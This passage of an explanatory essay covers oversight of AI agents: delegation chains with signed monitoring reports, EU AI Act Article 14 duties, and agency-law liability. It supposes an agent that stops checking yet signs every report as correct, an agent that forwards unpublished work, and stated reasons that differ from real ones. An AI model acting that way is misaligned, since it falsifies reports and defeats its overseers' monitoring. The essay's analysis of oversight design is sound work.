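Baum and colleagues limit their account of responsibility to one principal who oversees one or more agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, considers agents that pass work on to other agents or to people. For example, the secretary agent might arrange a conference trip by hiring an AI travel agent, which then hires a third agent to apply for the visa.

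Under this proposal, the delegating agent splits work into parts small enough to verify before assigning it. For example, if nobody could check the result of "organise the trip", the agent would divide it into booking a flight within budget, booking a hotel near the venue and completing a visa application. Agents and people then bid for the parts and show digital certificates of their skills. A contract sets out the standard of work, how often the contractor must report, which private data it may see and how much freedom it has. Permissions shrink at each step, so the visa agent would receive the passport details but not access to the mailbox.

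The researcher can't realistically watch the visa agent, and her secretary agent has no contract with it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore have each agent monitor the next one and send a signed report back up the chain. The travel agent checks the visa application, and the secretary agent judges whether the travel agent is good at such checks.

A signature proves who made a report but not that the report is true. Suppose 10 of every 100 visa applications contain a mistake, and the travel agent catches eight of them and passes all the correct ones. The secretary agent then receives 92 signed reports, two of them wrong. If the travel agent stops checking and signs everything, the secretary agent receives 100 reports, ten of them wrong, and the signatures are as valid as before. This is why Tomašev and colleagues want an outside body to certify each agent's monitoring.

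Tomašev and colleagues describe four ways to verify finished work. The delegator can inspect it, or a trusted auditor can. A cryptographic proof can show that a program ran as agreed without revealing the private data it used, though not that the program was the right one for the job. Several agents can also judge the result, with rewards for those who agree with the majority. This method is weak if the judges make the same mistakes, and Tomašev and colleagues also warn about markets in which most agents depend on a few underlying models.

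Like Baum and colleagues, they want the system to interrupt people selectively. Routine work should go through smoothly, since too many interruptions would cause fatigue, but when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, the interface should make the overseer give a reason or do something by hand. They call these deliberate obstacles to thoughtless approval "cognitive friction". Agents should also create friction by questioning ambiguous requests, even those their safety filters would allow. Otherwise a misunderstanding at the top of the chain can pass unchallenged through every agent below.

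Tomašev and colleagues also warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a situation in which a person with no meaningful control over the result absorbs the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Strict answerability could put the researcher in this position if people treated her duty to explain as an admission of guilt, or if the provider stayed silent once she had answered. Baum and colleagues guard against this by separating answerability from blame and by making the provider answer too. It would still be reasonable to ask, before naming anyone as overseer, what that person could change or stop.

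For long delegation chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. An AI system has no money of its own, so a company or an insurer would have to cover its liability, or someone would have to deposit a bond in advance. If the visa agent instead asks the researcher to approve a subcontractor she has never heard of, her approval adds little protection and lets everyone else blame her if something goes wrong.

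### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the system or identify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out.

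The article lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". An agenda written in advance helps with some of these more than others:

| The overseer must be able to | What an agenda contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it so as to detect anomalies and unexpected performance | A standard for judging what is unexpected | Someone has to monitor the system |
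| Remain aware of automation bias | Little | Awareness may not change behaviour |
| Interpret its output correctly | Reasons to compare with each action | The agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones |
| Decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | Rules that hold back certain actions for approval | Nobody can reverse an email that someone has read |
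| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Triggers that pause the agent | The stop control has to work at any moment |

Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14, and they match their technical requirements to four of the five abilities. They leave out the fifth, awareness of automation bias. It matters here too, because a researcher who reads an agent's well-written justifications every Friday may come to accept them as readily as a developer accepts commands.

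The article requires only that the provider enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, not that they be free of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce, and that by concentrating on providers the law neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A provider could perhaps meet the duty with an on-screen warning, even if the deployer gives each overseer more cases than she can read.

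On their own, rules set in advance are unlikely to satisfy Article 14, because it concerns oversight during use. Its reference to "any particular situation" suggests that a person must be able to step in in situations the agenda doesn't cover. But it does not generally require a person to approve each action. An agenda combined with live monitoring, a hold on irreversible actions and a reliable way to stop the agent could plausibly comply. The safe state after a stop also needs planning. If the researcher stops her agent halfway through moving ten meetings, some people will have the old time and others the new one.

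The law does require people to check individual results from one kind of system. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification by certain remote biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, before a deployer acts on it, and an agenda could not replace that check. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

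None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027. AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that only sorts a researcher's mail would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranked applicants for a job in her group might.

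Once the Act's duties apply, providers will have to make oversight possible, and Article 26 will require deployers to assign it to people with the necessary skills. Baum and colleagues think writing an agenda could be part of the deployer's duty. They also note that a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become a provider under Article 25, and that it is unsettled whether a detailed agenda counts as such a modification. If it does, a careful deployer that wrote one would take on provider obligations that a careless deployer would avoid by writing nothing.

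### Who pays for the damage

Strict answerability settles who must give an explanation but not who must pay compensation. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses American agency law as an analogy, without claiming that it applies directly to AI. Agency law assumes that instructions are incomplete, so a human agent must interpret them reasonably in light of what the principal wants and must sometimes ask for clarification. By that standard, the secretary agent that sent draft budget figures as a "routine reply" could be at fault even though the agenda did not forbid it.

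Under the rules Kolt describes, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful act if it was within the authority she gave, or if she ratified it, meaning she approved it afterwards. If an office manager learns that her agent claimed a private dinner as a business expense and keeps the money, she might have ratified the claim. A principal is also liable if her negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent caused harm. She is generally liable only for foreseeable harm.

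An agenda could therefore help or hurt the researcher in court. If she forbids the agent to send unpublished work, a leak falls outside its authority, and her inspection records are evidence that she took care. But the same rule proves that she foresaw the danger. If the log showed that the agent forwarded something it shouldn't have on Monday, and she didn't read the log, the collaborator's lawyer could use her agenda to argue that she was negligent.

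Kolt doubts that the limit to foreseeable harm suits AI agents, because their behaviour is so unpredictable. In the calendar leak, the researcher would owe the collaborator an explanation under strict answerability. But under a foreseeability rule she would probably owe no compensation, so the collaborator would bear the loss unless the provider was liable.

The law could also reward neglect. In agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control she has over it. Kolt quotes another legal scholar's warning that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Someone who wrote no agenda and read no logs would then be safer from liability than the researcher. A duty to supervise with reasonable care removes part of this advantage, since ignoring the agent would itself be negligent.

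Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The provider would then usually pay for a translation failure, because only it can change how the software handles the rules. The researcher would bear more of the liability if she had left unpublished work out of her agenda. Even then, the provider might share the cost, since it could have shipped the agent with a default rule against forwarding unpublished manuscripts and probably has far more money than she does.
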